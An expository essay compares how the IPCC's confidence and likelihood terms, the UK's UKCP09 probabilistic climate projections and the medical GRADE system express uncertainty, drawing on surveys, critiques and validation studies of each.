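In 2013 the climate panel applied its doubts about the models to the sea-level finding twice, by changing "very likely" to "likely" and by adding "medium confidence". A planner can't tell whether "likely" already includes all of that doubt or only some of it. Widening the range because of the medium confidence would count the doubt twice if "likely" includes all of it, while leaving the range alone would be too optimistic if it includes only some.

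The panel's authors disagree about how confidence differs from likelihood. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, interviewed 14 people who worked on the panel's special reports on land and on the oceans and ice. One said that "very confident" and "very likely" represent similar levels of trust in a finding. Most treated likelihood as the output of a model or statistical analysis, and confidence as the authors' opinion of that output. On this view, a poor model could produce a "very likely" result that nobody had much confidence in. Van der Bles and colleagues describe the panel's scales in a similar way.

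One team had quantitative projections for glaciers but considered the models rather simple, so it dropped the likelihood terms and reported only medium confidence. The author who described this to Janzwood said the team had not done it consistently and was not sure it should.

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, tested how the panel's authors interpret the scales. In 2018 they sent an online survey to scientists working on the Sixth Assessment and its special reports. It asked, among other things, what range of probabilities best represented a finding described as, for example, "likely" with "medium confidence". They counted an answer as correct if the whole range fell within the official one.

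| Phrase | Official range | Answers within it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

The test was strict, since an answer of 60% to 80% for "likely" would fail. Many people who opened the survey also skipped questions. But strictness alone does not explain the gap between high and medium confidence, because "likely" has the same official meaning at both levels. The scientists gave wider ranges, shifted towards 50%, when confidence was medium. Many evidently let the confidence level change the probability, contrary to the rules.

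### Two levels of confidence for one finding

The authors' confusion can produce findings that seem to contradict each other. In 2013 the panel reported on climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. It gave these two findings, among others:

- Climate sensitivity is likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C (high confidence).
- It is very unlikely to be greater than 6°C (medium confidence).

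In the first finding, the probability of a sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C is at least 66%, so the probability of one above 6°C is at most about a third. Since this limit follows from a high-confidence finding, it should have high confidence too. Yet the second finding, also about sensitivities above 6°C, has only medium confidence. It is not obvious which grade applies to such sensitivities.

Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill proposed a solution in 2018. They would attach the confidence level to the stated probability instead of to the outcome. The panel could then say two things about a sensitivity above 6°C:

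- The chance is at most 10% (medium confidence).
- The chance is at most 33% (high confidence).

The two claims are compatible because the second is less precise. Similarly, someone might be fairly sure that a train will be less than five minutes late and very sure that it will be less than half an hour late. Without doing more research, authors could give a wider range with higher confidence or a narrower range with lower confidence.

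To make this precise, the three philosophers use the nested sets of probabilities from Hill's decision model, with one set for each confidence level. Findings about the same quantity are consistent if a single series of nested sets can produce them all.

The proposal also preserves information that a likelihood alone would omit. The panel gave the same range for climate sensitivity, 1.5 to 4.5°C, in 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013. Research had grown a great deal by 2013, and a higher confidence level could show this even with an unchanged range.

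The 2018 proposal would reverse the panel's 2021 labels for sea level. The panel gave its narrow range medium confidence and associated the wider one with low confidence, because "low" described the experts' trust in the ice-cliff model and the elicitation. Under the proposal, a wider range of probabilities gets more confidence because it allows for more possibilities. To use invented figures, authors might say with low confidence that the chance of a rise above 1.6 metres is at most 2%, and with high confidence that it is at most 20%. A planner considering expensive foundations would find the second statement more useful than "cannot be ruled out". But a planner used to the panel's present habits could easily take "high confidence" to mean that 20% was the better estimate.

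Kause and colleagues see their survey as conflicting with the proposal, because the scientists gave wider ranges for medium confidence than for high. But the two may be compatible. Helgeson, Bradley and Hill hold the evidence fixed and ask how confidence changes as the range widens. The survey kept the word "likely" fixed and lowered the confidence. Lower confidence suggests weaker evidence, so a wider range is sensible. Still, the result suggests that authors would need careful training to use the system as intended.

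Katharine Mach, who co-wrote the 2010 guidance, and several colleagues suggested a different change in 2017. They would replace the confidence scale with a description of scientific understanding as limited, emerging, medium, divergent or robust. A planner who read "divergent" would at least know that scientists disagree, which "low confidence" does not show. Mach and her colleagues also preferred to give likelihood alone when authors can estimate it. That would be simpler, but two findings with the same likelihood would then look equally well supported.

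### What gets into the summaries

Mach and colleagues counted the graded terms in the Fourth and Fifth Assessments, and Janzwood extended the count to three special reports published in 2018 and 2019. Summaries for policymakers had an average of 4.3 such terms per page in the Fourth Assessment and about 11 in the two reports of 2019. Nearly all of the increase in variety had gone the other way, with one scale crowding out the others:

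| Special report | Confidence terms as a share of all graded terms in the summary |
|---|---|
| Global warming of 1.5°C (2018) | 79.4% |
| Land (2019) | 93.6% |
| Oceans and ice (2019) | 98.5% |

The InterAcademy Council had wanted every working group to rate evidence and agreement in its summary, but the ratings almost disappeared from these summaries. Authors still used them in the chapters, so a policymaker who reads "medium confidence" usually has to go to the chapter to find out whether the evidence was thin or the scientists disagreed.

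The choice of scale also depends on who is writing. In the report on 1.5°C of warming, one chapter contained 71% of the likelihood terms used in the chapters, and its team included 42% of the report's authors from the physical science group. Kause and colleagues found that 81% of physical scientists said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very often, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. One respondent said human choices and values are hard to fit into the panel's confidence language.

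Even authors who know the rules do not always apply them. The guidance says not to assign a confidence level when evidence is limited and agreement is low, but only 12% of those surveyed declined to assign one. Some of Janzwood's interviewees said their teams added the graded terms after writing the text, once they knew which findings would go into the chapter's summary. One had been strongly encouraged to end every section with a graded sentence. Others blamed deadlines, since most authors do this work on top of their normal jobs.

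Low-confidence findings were fairly common in the chapters but rare in the summaries. The authors told Janzwood that space was short and that governments would ask why they were hearing about things the scientists did not know. That reasoning, strictly applied, would have kept the 2-metre rise out of the 2021 summary. The summary included the figure under the kind of exception that the guidance makes for subjects of major concern.

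### Is the language too cautious?

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues think the panel's language makes climate science sound less certain than it is. They counted 3,191 graded terms in the 2013 physical science report, 1,979 for confidence and 1,212 for likelihood. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were between "low" and "medium", and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The most extreme grades, such as "very high confidence" and "virtually certain", made up no more than 8% of any part of the report they examined.

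These counts are weak evidence that the panel is too cautious, partly because they leave out its firmest findings, which authors can state as facts without a grade. The summary states as fact, for example, that the climate system has taken up energy since the Industrial Revolution, but it grades ten separate influences on the energy balance and gives six of them low or medium confidence. The average grade therefore depends mostly on how many difficult details the authors chose to discuss. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues recognise this problem and propose a top grade for facts, so that readers do not assume an ungraded statement was never assessed.

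Calibration would be a fairer test. If far more than two-thirds of the outcomes that the panel calls only "likely" happened, the language would be too cautious in the ordinary sense. Even a perfect record would fit the official definition of "likely", which covers probabilities up to 100%, but readers would have received less information than the panel could have given them.

The panel's sea level projections offer some direct support for the charge. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues cite research from 2014 arguing that the bottom of the likely range for sea level rise should be more than 10 centimetres higher than the panel's. In 2021 the panel raised the bottom from 0.52 to 0.63 metres for very high emissions, although part of the difference may come from the change of scenario. In each report since 2007, the panel has raised the top of the range and said more about what could lie above it.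 Its claim about the Himalayan glaciers is a counterexample, because it greatly overstated the danger.

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues suspect that political attacks have made the panel's authors cautious, an effect they call "seepage". A false alarm would damage the panel's credibility, while an underestimate might attract little notice for decades. The researchers cite a study that found the panel's language more cautious and less emotional than that of a rival group that rejects its conclusions. This is consistent with seepage, but scientists under no political pressure might also write more cautiously than campaigners.

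The planner may need to act on a danger long before it becomes "likely", because a sea wall that is too low may lead to deaths, whereas building it too high wastes money. The guidance tells authors to describe improbable outcomes with severe consequences. The panel's caution does the most harm when authors omit such outcomes, as they did when they left rapid ice flow out of the 2007 range, and much less when they include one and mark it "low confidence".

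Courts may find that the panel says too little about the middle of the probability scale. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* (2021) recommends that the panel routinely use "more likely than not", because many legal cases depend on whether a claim is more probable than its denial. A finding with a 60% chance would meet that standard but could not be called "likely". The article adds that "medium confidence" is broadly equivalent to "more likely than not". That is close to the panel's 2007 definition of about 5 in 10, but the 2010 guidance was meant to stop people from reading confidence levels as probabilities.

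## The UK climate projections of 2009

The UK Climate Projections of 2009 (UKCP09), part of a government programme on adapting to climate change, gave a full probability distribution for each of many local changes. This was far more precise than a rating such as "medium confidence", which is of little use to a planner choosing the size of a storm drain. But a full distribution can hide doubt about the model behind it just as easily as a single probability such as "5%".

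The projections covered the country in squares 25 km across, small enough to give London and Oxford different projections. For each square, planners could look up changes in measures such as the temperature of the warmest summer day or the precipitation on the wettest winter day, for overlapping 30-year periods up to 2100. In central London, for example, the central estimate under medium emissions was a 20% to 30% fall in summer rainfall. Worked examples applied the projections to overheating buildings, flood management, forestry and snowfall in Snowdonia.

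### From 297 model runs to a probability

*An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections* (Frigg, Smith and Stainforth, 2015) explains the method, then criticises it. The Met Office's Hadley Centre began with its own global climate model, which divided the atmosphere into boxes about 300 km wide. Clouds are much smaller than that, so the model represented them with formulas. Nobody knows the exact values of the settings in these formulas, such as the speed at which ice falls out of a cloud.

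1. **Varying the settings.** Experts picked the 31 settings they thought mattered most and gave a plausible range for each. For most settings, the team treated values in the middle three-quarters of the range as equally probable, with the probability falling to zero at the ends. It then ran the model 297 times. All but 17 of these runs used a simplified version whose ocean had no currents and was 50 metres deep everywhere.
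2. **Filling the gaps.** Trying just two values of each setting in every combination would take more than two billion runs. The team instead built an *emulator*, a statistical stand-in that estimates from the existing runs what the model would have produced with other settings, and how far off that estimate might be.
3. **Weighting by the past.** Settings that reproduced past observations better received more weight, according to Bayes' rule.
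4. **Allowing for the model's own errors.** No choice of settings makes the model perfect, so the team added a "discrepancy" term for the errors that remained.
5. **Adding local detail.** A regional model converted the results to the 25 km grid. The team also had to spread the changes over the century, because the simplified runs gave only the eventual effect of doubling carbon dioxide.

The fourth step deals with model uncertainty. In outline,

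true climate = best version of the model + discrepancy

Nobody can measure the discrepancy for a future climate, so the team used 12 other climate models in place of the real world. It treated each in turn as the truth, found the settings that brought the Hadley Centre's model closest to it, and recorded the remaining difference. The team then used the average and spread of the 12 differences to define a bell curve for the discrepancy.

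Suppose, with invented figures, that one version of the model has a town warming by 2°C and another has it warming by 4°C. They start with equal weight, but past observations are three times as probable under the first, so the weights become 75% and 25%. The comparison with other models gives a discrepancy that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. That turns each prediction into a bell curve, and the chance of more than 3°C of warming is

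0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 98% = 26%

### Errors that all the models share

Frigg and colleagues object that differences between models cannot stand in for the difference between models and the world. All climate models run on computers with limited power, so they share some errors. For example, their mountain ranges are too low and too smooth, and they poorly simulate "blocking", in which a stalled weather system holds the same conditions over a region. If twelve models share an error, comparing them with one another will not reveal it, so the discrepancy will leave it out.

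In the invented town, suppose that every model omits a process that would add 1°C, but only in a world warmer than any yet observed. Neither past observations nor the other models would reveal it. With the process included, the chance of more than 3°C of warming is

0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 100% ≈ 63%

A planner who received the 26% figure would have had no warning of this, and might have been reassured that it already allowed for model error. Frigg and colleagues worry more that the published distributions are in the wrong place than that they are too narrow. They compare the task to predicting Mercury's orbit with Newton's physics. The orbit departs slightly from Newton's laws, and nobody could find the size of that departure by comparing one Newtonian model with another.

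They also doubt that the model was close enough to the real climate for an added error term to correct it. In simulations of the twentieth century, the leading climate models all showed warming, but their average global temperatures differed by as much as 3°C. These differences matter even to planners who need only the amount of change, because snow, sea ice and vegetation depend on the actual temperature and affect how much a place warms. In an earlier test, some of the scientists who produced the projections had compared 53 versions of the simplified model with observations of 32 climate variables. On average, the versions missed by 5 to 8 standard deviations.

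The starting probabilities for the settings raise the same problem as the even weights for the two models of the chemical plant. Suppose ice falls out of clouds at a speed between 1 and 4 units. If every speed is equally probable, there is a 50% chance that the speed is below 2.5. But a scientist could equally well describe the process by how long the ice stays in the cloud, which is inversely proportional to the speed. If every duration is equally probable, there is a 50% chance that the speed is below 1.6. The team tried two other starting distributions and found only modest effects on the results, but Frigg and colleagues reply that both were too similar to the original to show whether the choice matters.

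### The authors' defence, and the next projections

Geoff Jenkins, James Murphy and David Sexton, who led the work on the projections, and their colleagues knew about the shared errors. In passages that Frigg and colleagues quote, they called their discrepancy "a likely lower bound" on the uncertainty from errors in the model's structure. They defended the method by arguing that different models' errors are partly independent, and that the average of many models matches today's climate better than any single model does. The models also included, if imperfectly, all the major processes known to be likely to affect the climate over the next century. They considered the projections suitable for decisions that had to be made "on the basis of current knowledge".

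This is close to Broome's advice to do one's best with the probabilities one has. A water company laying a pipe this year can't wait for better models. Still, a lower bound on uncertainty is hard to use. The company learns that the curve should be wider but not by how much, and a shared error would also shift the curve in an unknown direction. An anonymous referee suggested to Frigg and colleagues that the figures, given all their caveats, were never meant for planners to rely on directly. Frigg and colleagues pointed to the worked examples, which relied on them in that way. They also noted that the project had promised its results before anyone had published a workable method for producing them.

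The next projections, UKCP18, came out in 2018. They kept the probabilities but also included sets of individual model runs, which planners can use as examples of possible futures without attaching a probability to each. The guidance warned that the probabilities depend on the models and methods used and do not cover every possible outcome.

### A slightly wrong model of a fish pond

Some of the same critics make a more general argument, that even a tiny error in a model's equations can ruin its probabilities. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, illustrate it with an imaginary pond. Let r be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that the share a week later will be

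4r(1 − r)

The true rule, after some simplification, is

3.92r(1 − r) + 0.32r²(1 − r)²

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 over one week. But both are *nonlinear*, meaning that effects are not proportional to causes, and small differences can grow. If the pond starts 30% full, the forecaster's rule gives 84.0% after one week and the true rule gives 83.7%. After eight weeks they give 45% and 35%, and after ten weeks 4% and 35%.

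Part of this is ordinary chaos, in which a small error in the starting count also grows. A forecaster with the right equation can deal with chaos by running the equation from many possible starting counts and reporting the spread of results as probabilities. Frigg and colleagues did this with 1,024 starting counts under each rule. The two distributions overlapped well after four weeks but hardly at all after eight. When they repeated the exercise from 2,048 different starting distributions, the forecaster's probabilities at eight weeks were about right in only a quarter of cases.

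Even the four-week forecasts were not good enough for setting betting odds. Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that set its odds from these forecasts and gamblers who knew only those odds. Each gambler followed a simple rule, such as always betting on outcomes with a stated chance between one in sixteen and one in eight. In all 2,048 simulations, the casino lost its £1 million within 40 rounds.

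A Bayesian would tell the casino to spread its belief over many models instead of trusting one. Frigg and colleagues answer that nobody can list all the possible models, and that there is no obvious way to divide probability among them. They would have the casino offer less generous odds, for instance by treating every outcome as having at least a 20% chance. In their example, this kept the casino in business. An event with a 95% chance in the model would stay at 95%, while the chance of it not happening would rise from 5% to 20%. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so they are no longer probabilities. They work more like the separate buying and selling prices of a person with imprecise probabilities.

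### Does the climate behave like the pond?

Thompson and Smith, in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, sum up the problem by noting that a model's equations can be arbitrarily close to the correct ones without its solutions being close to the correct solutions. The term "hawkmoth effect" plays on the "butterfly effect" of chaos theory. Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, reply that the case against climate models rests on a weak analogy.

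Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) argue in *An antidote for hawkmoths* that climate projections differ in an important way, because they estimate how averages will shift as greenhouse gases build up rather than following the weather forward from a known starting point. The pond example gives this reply some support, since the distributions from the right and wrong rules look similar again by weeks 16 and 32. Frigg and colleagues reported this themselves but cautioned that it need not happen in other systems. The conditions acting on the climate also keep changing, unlike those acting on the pond.

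Winsberg and his co-authors also think the argument proves too much. If small errors ruin the quantitative predictions of nonlinear models, they ruin not only forecasts of London's rainfall but also estimates of how much of the recent warming people have caused. Scientists use such models for these estimates because nobody can observe a world without human emissions. Frigg and colleagues say that basic physics and observations are evidence enough of human-caused climate change. Nabergall and his co-authors answer that discarding the evidence from models would still weaken the case.

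Their other criticisms are mathematical. Frigg and colleagues had argued that most complex systems probably lack *structural stability*, the property that a small enough change to the equations never alters the system's behaviour very much. Nabergall and colleagues point out that a system lacks this property if even one nearby set of equations behaves differently, which does not mean that most nearby equations do or that the errors will be large. The solar system is not structurally stable, yet astronomers predict it very well. They also do not accept that the two pond rules are close. A rule made by adding a small enough amount of any function to the forecaster's rule would pass the one-week test, so some rules that pass are bound to go badly wrong, while others will stay accurate indefinitely.

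They agree that a model's structure sometimes matters a great deal. A week or more before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, a European weather model predicted that it would hit New York, while an American one predicted that it would head out to sea. They conclude that scientists have to check each kind of prediction separately. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject these criticisms and maintain that errors in an unstable model limit its forecasts in principle.

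Nabergall and colleagues are more convincing about how much the pond example proves, since a single case cannot show how often small errors are ruinous. But the case against UKCP09 holds without the pond if the models share errors that matter at the 25 km scale. Nabergall and colleagues themselves call regional projections particularly difficult, because global models flatten the landscape.

### Reporting what the experts believe

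Parker and Risbey, in *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*, use UKCP09 as an example of what can go wrong when someone decides in advance that the answer will be a precise probability. They propose two requirements for any report of uncertainty. *Faithfulness* means describing how uncertain the experts actually think the matter is. *Completeness* means accounting for every significant source of uncertainty and all the available evidence.

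If scientists know that their calculation leaves out an important source of error but publish its result as their uncertainty, the report is both incomplete and unfaithful to what they believe. By this standard, calling the discrepancy a lower bound was faithful, but the distributions that planners downloaded were not.

Such failures can change decisions. Parker and Risbey imagine an official who will adopt a policy only if the chance of some outcome is above 65%. The official goes ahead if the experts report 70%, but may not if they report 60% to 80%, which is what they actually believe. Where the evidence is too weak for a range of probabilities, Parker and Risbey recommend that experts give a range of plausible values, give only the direction of change, or admit that they know almost nothing.

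Completeness seems to ask for the impossible, because nobody can list the things that nobody has thought of. Parker and Risbey reply that experts can judge whether such surprises are likely without knowing what they will be. They name five warning signs:

| Warning sign | In the case of the climate |
|---|---|
| The system is complex | Many processes interact, and the climate has changed abruptly before |
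| Knowledge of it is limited | Scientists understand some cloud and carbon processes poorly |
| The experts are overconfident | Hard to tell, since few long-term projections have come due |
| It has caused surprises before | Nobody foresaw the ozone hole over Antarctica |
| Conditions are new | Greenhouse gases are rising fast |

By contrast, someone who takes an aspirin for a familiar kind of headache runs almost no risk of this sort of surprise.

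The warning signs can show that an estimate should be less precise, but not by how much. Parker and Risbey think experts can rarely justify an exact probability of surprise. Leonard Smith, one of UKCP09's critics, wants them to try to state the chance that the outcome will fall well outside the range from the models. Experts can also test a range by imagining that the true value is 10% above its top. If they can easily explain how that might happen, the range is too narrow.

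Planners can add a rough safety margin of their own. Parker and Risbey suggest that someone who wants protection against any outcome with more than a 5% chance might prepare for every outcome to which the published distribution gives more than 1%. The planner still has to guess how large the margin should be, but does so knowingly.

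## Grading the certainty of medical evidence

Medical researchers also publish ranges that leave out some possible errors. When several trials have tested a treatment, reviewers pool them in a *meta-analysis*, which produces an estimate of the effect and a 95% *confidence interval*, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies. The interval allows for sampling error, the luck of which patients ended up in which group. It does not allow for mistakes in how researchers ran the trials or for trials they never published.

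Most bodies that write treatment guidelines express these other doubts with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) report in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence* that GRADE grew out of a review of 106 older rating systems, none of which could separate strong evidence from weak. More than 110 professional organisations have endorsed it.

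### How reviewers reach a grade

Reviewers give the evidence for each outcome of a treatment one of four grades of certainty. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the official definitions of the grades, and *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* lists the standard wording for each.

| Grade | Meaning | Standard wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very probably close to the estimate | the treatment reduces the risk |
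| Moderate | The true effect is likely to be close, but could be substantially different | it probably reduces the risk |
| Low | The true effect may well be substantially different | it may reduce the risk |
| Very low | There is very little reason to trust the estimate | the effects are very uncertain |

GRADE uses "probably" to express a grade of confidence, and it assigns no numbers to its words. In an American intelligence report, "probably" would mean a likelihood of 55% to 80%.

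Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at "high". Evidence from observational studies, in which patients or their doctors decide, starts at "low", because the treated and untreated groups may differ in ways that statistical adjustment can't remove. Observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy cut heart attacks by 40% to 50%, and doctors advised millions of women to take it, but a large randomised trial later found that it increased them.

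From the starting level, reviewers move the grade down or up. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists five reasons to lower it, each of which can cost one or two levels:

- **Risk of bias:** the studies had flaws, such as patients knowing which treatment they received.
- **Imprecision:** the confidence interval is too wide to settle the question.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies disagree with one another.
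- **Indirectness:** the studies covered different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question.
- **Publication bias:** researchers have probably left some results unpublished.

Reviewers can raise the certainty rating for three reasons, mainly in observational studies: the effect is large, it grows with the dose, or any remaining differences between the groups would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

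The starting levels have an exception. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study without a comparison group that followed more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy. Within 30 days, 0.85 per 1,000 were in hospital with a perforated bowel. Since this almost never happens to anyone else in a given month, the study is as good as a rigorous trial for measuring that harm.

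### Brain stimulation, graded step by step

Repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation (rTMS) uses magnetic pulses to stimulate the brain. *Efficacy and Evidence Certainty of High‐Frequency rTMS for Cognitive Impairment* graded 54 results from earlier meta-analyses of whether rTMS helps people with impaired thinking. One meta-analysis estimated an improvement in overall cognition of 1.64 standard deviations, with an interval from 1.03 to 2.27. If test scores follow a bell curve, that would lift the average patient above about 95% of untreated patients.

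| Step | Finding | Grade after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Randomised trials | High |
| Inconsistency | Very serious: real differences between studies, rather than chance, account for about 80% of the variation in results | Low |
| Risk of bias | Suspected | Very low |
| Imprecision | None: the whole interval is far above zero | Very low |
| Indirectness | None listed | Very low |
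| Publication bias | A statistical test found no sign of it | Very low |

Another meta-analysis of the same treatment found a far smaller benefit but received a better grade.

| Improvement in overall cognition | 95% interval | Grade | Reasons for lowering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 1.03 to 2.27 | Very low | Very serious inconsistency, suspected bias |
| 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.28 | Moderate | Suspected bias |

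Both intervals exclude zero, and judged on the intervals alone, the first result looks more impressive. The intervals do not overlap, so sampling error is a poor explanation for the gap. The two analyses may have covered different patients, or the trials behind the larger figure may have been flawed.

Recruiting more patients would narrow either interval without removing any bias. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite a finding that trials without proper blinding exaggerate treatment effects by 13% on average. Suppose a drug does nothing, but poor blinding makes it appear to lower the odds of death by 13%. As the trials grow, the interval narrows around a 13% reduction instead of zero. The UK climate projections had the same weakness because all the models shared some errors.

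The grade partly overlaps with the interval, because imprecision is a reason to lower the grade. A reader who sees a wide interval next to "low certainty" may count the same doubt twice, as a planner may with the climate panel's "likely, medium confidence". Listing the reasons for a grade only partly helps. Two of the brain-stimulation results, both for planning and self-control, have the same listed reasons (imprecision and suspected bias), yet one is graded "low" and the other "very low". The "very low" result has a wider interval and may have lost two levels for imprecision.

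Imprecision also depends on what people care about. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, which found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval of 6 to 52 fewer.

| What the grade is about | Does the interval cross the threshold? | Lower the grade? |
|---|---|---|
| The drugs prevent some deaths | No | No |
| They prevent at least 5 deaths per 1,000 | No | No |
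| They prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000 | Yes | Yes |

If nothing else is wrong with the trials, the same evidence is "high" for the first two claims and "moderate" for the third. Someone has to decide how many prevented deaths would make the treatment worthwhile, and Guyatt and colleagues want that choice to reflect patients' values. Reviewers who would rather leave the choice to a guideline panel can usually grade the claim that there is any effect instead.

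### Strong advice on weak evidence

A guideline panel judges how strongly to recommend a treatment separately from how certain the evidence is. As *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition interventions* explains, a strong recommendation means that most patients should receive the treatment, while a weak one means that the right choice may vary with a patient's values. *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, a guideline on food allergy in children, lists harms, cost, fairness and practicality among the factors its panel weighed besides certainty.

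Judging the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation lets a panel give clear advice even when it admits that the evidence is poor. It also keeps a panel from treating good evidence as enough to decide a question that depends on values. For example, excellent trials might show that a drug shortens a cold by three hours and causes nausea, and many people would sensibly decline it.

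Panels normally need high or moderate certainty for a strong recommendation, but GRADE allows exceptions. A panel may strongly recommend a fairly safe treatment for a disease that is likely to kill the patient, even if the evidence that it works is weak. Going without the treatment can be riskier than taking it, as with the vaccine in Hill's example.

A panel may also recommend strongly against a treatment with doubtful benefits and clear harms. Doctors once advised thousands of women with breast cancer to have highly toxic stem cell transplants, because comparisons with past patients suggested about 50% better disease-free survival. Randomised trials later overturned that finding. A panel using GRADE could have advised against the transplants before the trial results were available, because their toxicity was already well established.

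### Agreement between raters

A grade is of little use if it depends mainly on who assigned it. Researchers measure agreement between raters on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) had 15 members of the GRADE working group and 10 students rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE.

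| Raters | Agreement by impression | Agreement with GRADE |
|---|---|---|
| Working group members | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Students | 0.31 | 0.66 |

GRADE more than doubled agreement among both students and experts, and the students agreed nearly as closely as the experts did. But the raters had just completed two training exercises, and many of the researchers had helped to develop the system.

Other tests found less agreement. In *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews*, two reviewers graded 51 outcomes from one review, with an overall agreement score of 0.44. Their agreement scores were 0.84 on inconsistency but only 0.18 on imprecision. The low score on imprecision is surprising because both reviewers could see the same confidence intervals, but they may have had different ideas of how wide was too wide. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) tested GRADE on network meta-analyses, which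 compare many treatments at once, partly through indirect evidence. Agreement was moderate to substantial, though the median time to grade each network ranged from 160 to 481 minutes.

### Do the grades predict anything?

If "high certainty" means that an estimate is close to the truth, later studies should change it very little. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) tested this in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, using a slightly adapted version of GRADE. They took 50 sets of trials from reviews by Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. Each set contained more than eight trials, and Cochrane's reviewers had graded all 50 as high. Gartlehner and colleagues then prepared 160 summaries that showed only the earliest trials in a set, such as the first four or the first six. Two of 13 professional reviewers graded each summary without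 knowing the final result. Agreement between the two was 0.56.

An early estimate counted as stable if it was similar in size to the final one and its *statistical significance* (roughly, whether the interval excluded "no effect") did not change. In an earlier survey, 208 people who write or use such reviews had said how often they expected estimates with each grade to stay stable. The results matched their expectations only for "moderate" estimates. They expected at least 86% of "high" estimates to stay stable, but only 71% to 76% did, depending on how similar the sizes had to be. They expected no more than 33% of estimates with the bottom grade to stay stable, but 54% did, even under the strictest definition.

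Gartlehner and colleagues also calculated how well the grades separated stable estimates from unstable ones. Their measure was the chance that a randomly chosen stable estimate had a better grade than a randomly chosen unstable one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.50, and the grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58. Ties are common with only four grades, which pulls the score towards 0.50, but the result is still poor. The researchers, two of whom belonged to the GRADE working group, concluded that many of the low grades were too strict.

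The choice of trials may have exaggerated that strictness. Every set of trials had ended up with a high grade, so the sample left out questions where the evidence stayed poor and early estimates might have changed more.

The later study *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) avoided this problem by following 150 Cochrane reviews of all grades until their authors updated them with new data. It reports how many results kept both their direction and their statistical significance.

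| Original grade | Reviews | Unchanged after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

By this test, a "high" grade is informative, but the three lower grades are hard to tell apart. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues also analysed 150 pairs of Cochrane analyses in *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence represents true effects*, but asked whether the effect size stayed within 10% of the original. The chance of this fell by about 20% with each step down in grade, so all four grades were informative on this measure. With a 5% margin, the differences between grades were less clear, although high-certainty estimates still stayed within the margin more often than the rest (53% against 25%).

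Some of the success of the "high" grade may come from the confidence interval alone. Reviewers lower the grade when an interval is wide, so high-certainty results tend to have narrow intervals, which makes them less likely to gain or lose statistical significance when new data arrive. A better test of what the grade adds would compare results with equally wide intervals but different grades.

Stability is also only a stand-in for truth. Gartlehner and colleagues used it because the true effect is rarely known. If every new trial repeats the old trials' flaws, the estimate can stay stable but wrong. Stability is close to what Friedman and Zeckhauser call responsiveness.

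Evidence grades often stay the same when reviews are updated. In *The quality of evidence for medical interventions does not improve or worsen*, Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2020) examined 608 Cochrane reviews from 2013 and 2014 and found 151 with usable updates. The grade of the main outcome was the same in 103 of them, lower in 28 and higher in 20. Six rose to "high", and 15 of the 151 updated reviews had that grade in total. An article on the study in Medical Xpress (2020) offers two possible explanations: researchers under pressure to publish keep producing poor trials, or GRADE is too strict. The study cannot distinguish between them because it did not check whether the estimates had changed.

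In a 2022 study, Djulbegovic and colleagues compared 207 pairs of original and updated reviews. Evidence in the two lower grades had about twice the odds of changing category as evidence in the two upper ones. But the effects changed by about the same amount on average whether the evidence had moved up or down. They concluded from this that GRADE urgently needs refining. The comparison is weak support for that conclusion, because only 16 of the reviews in it had moved down, and the result was compatible with anything from a halving to a doubling of the odds ratio.

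### Criticism and the simplified version

Djulbegovic and colleagues blame the way GRADE adds up different kinds of flaw. Poor blinding tends to exaggerate a benefit, while a small sample can make an estimate too high or too low, yet GRADE may lower the certainty rating by one level for either. Two estimates can therefore have the same grade but need quite different corrections.

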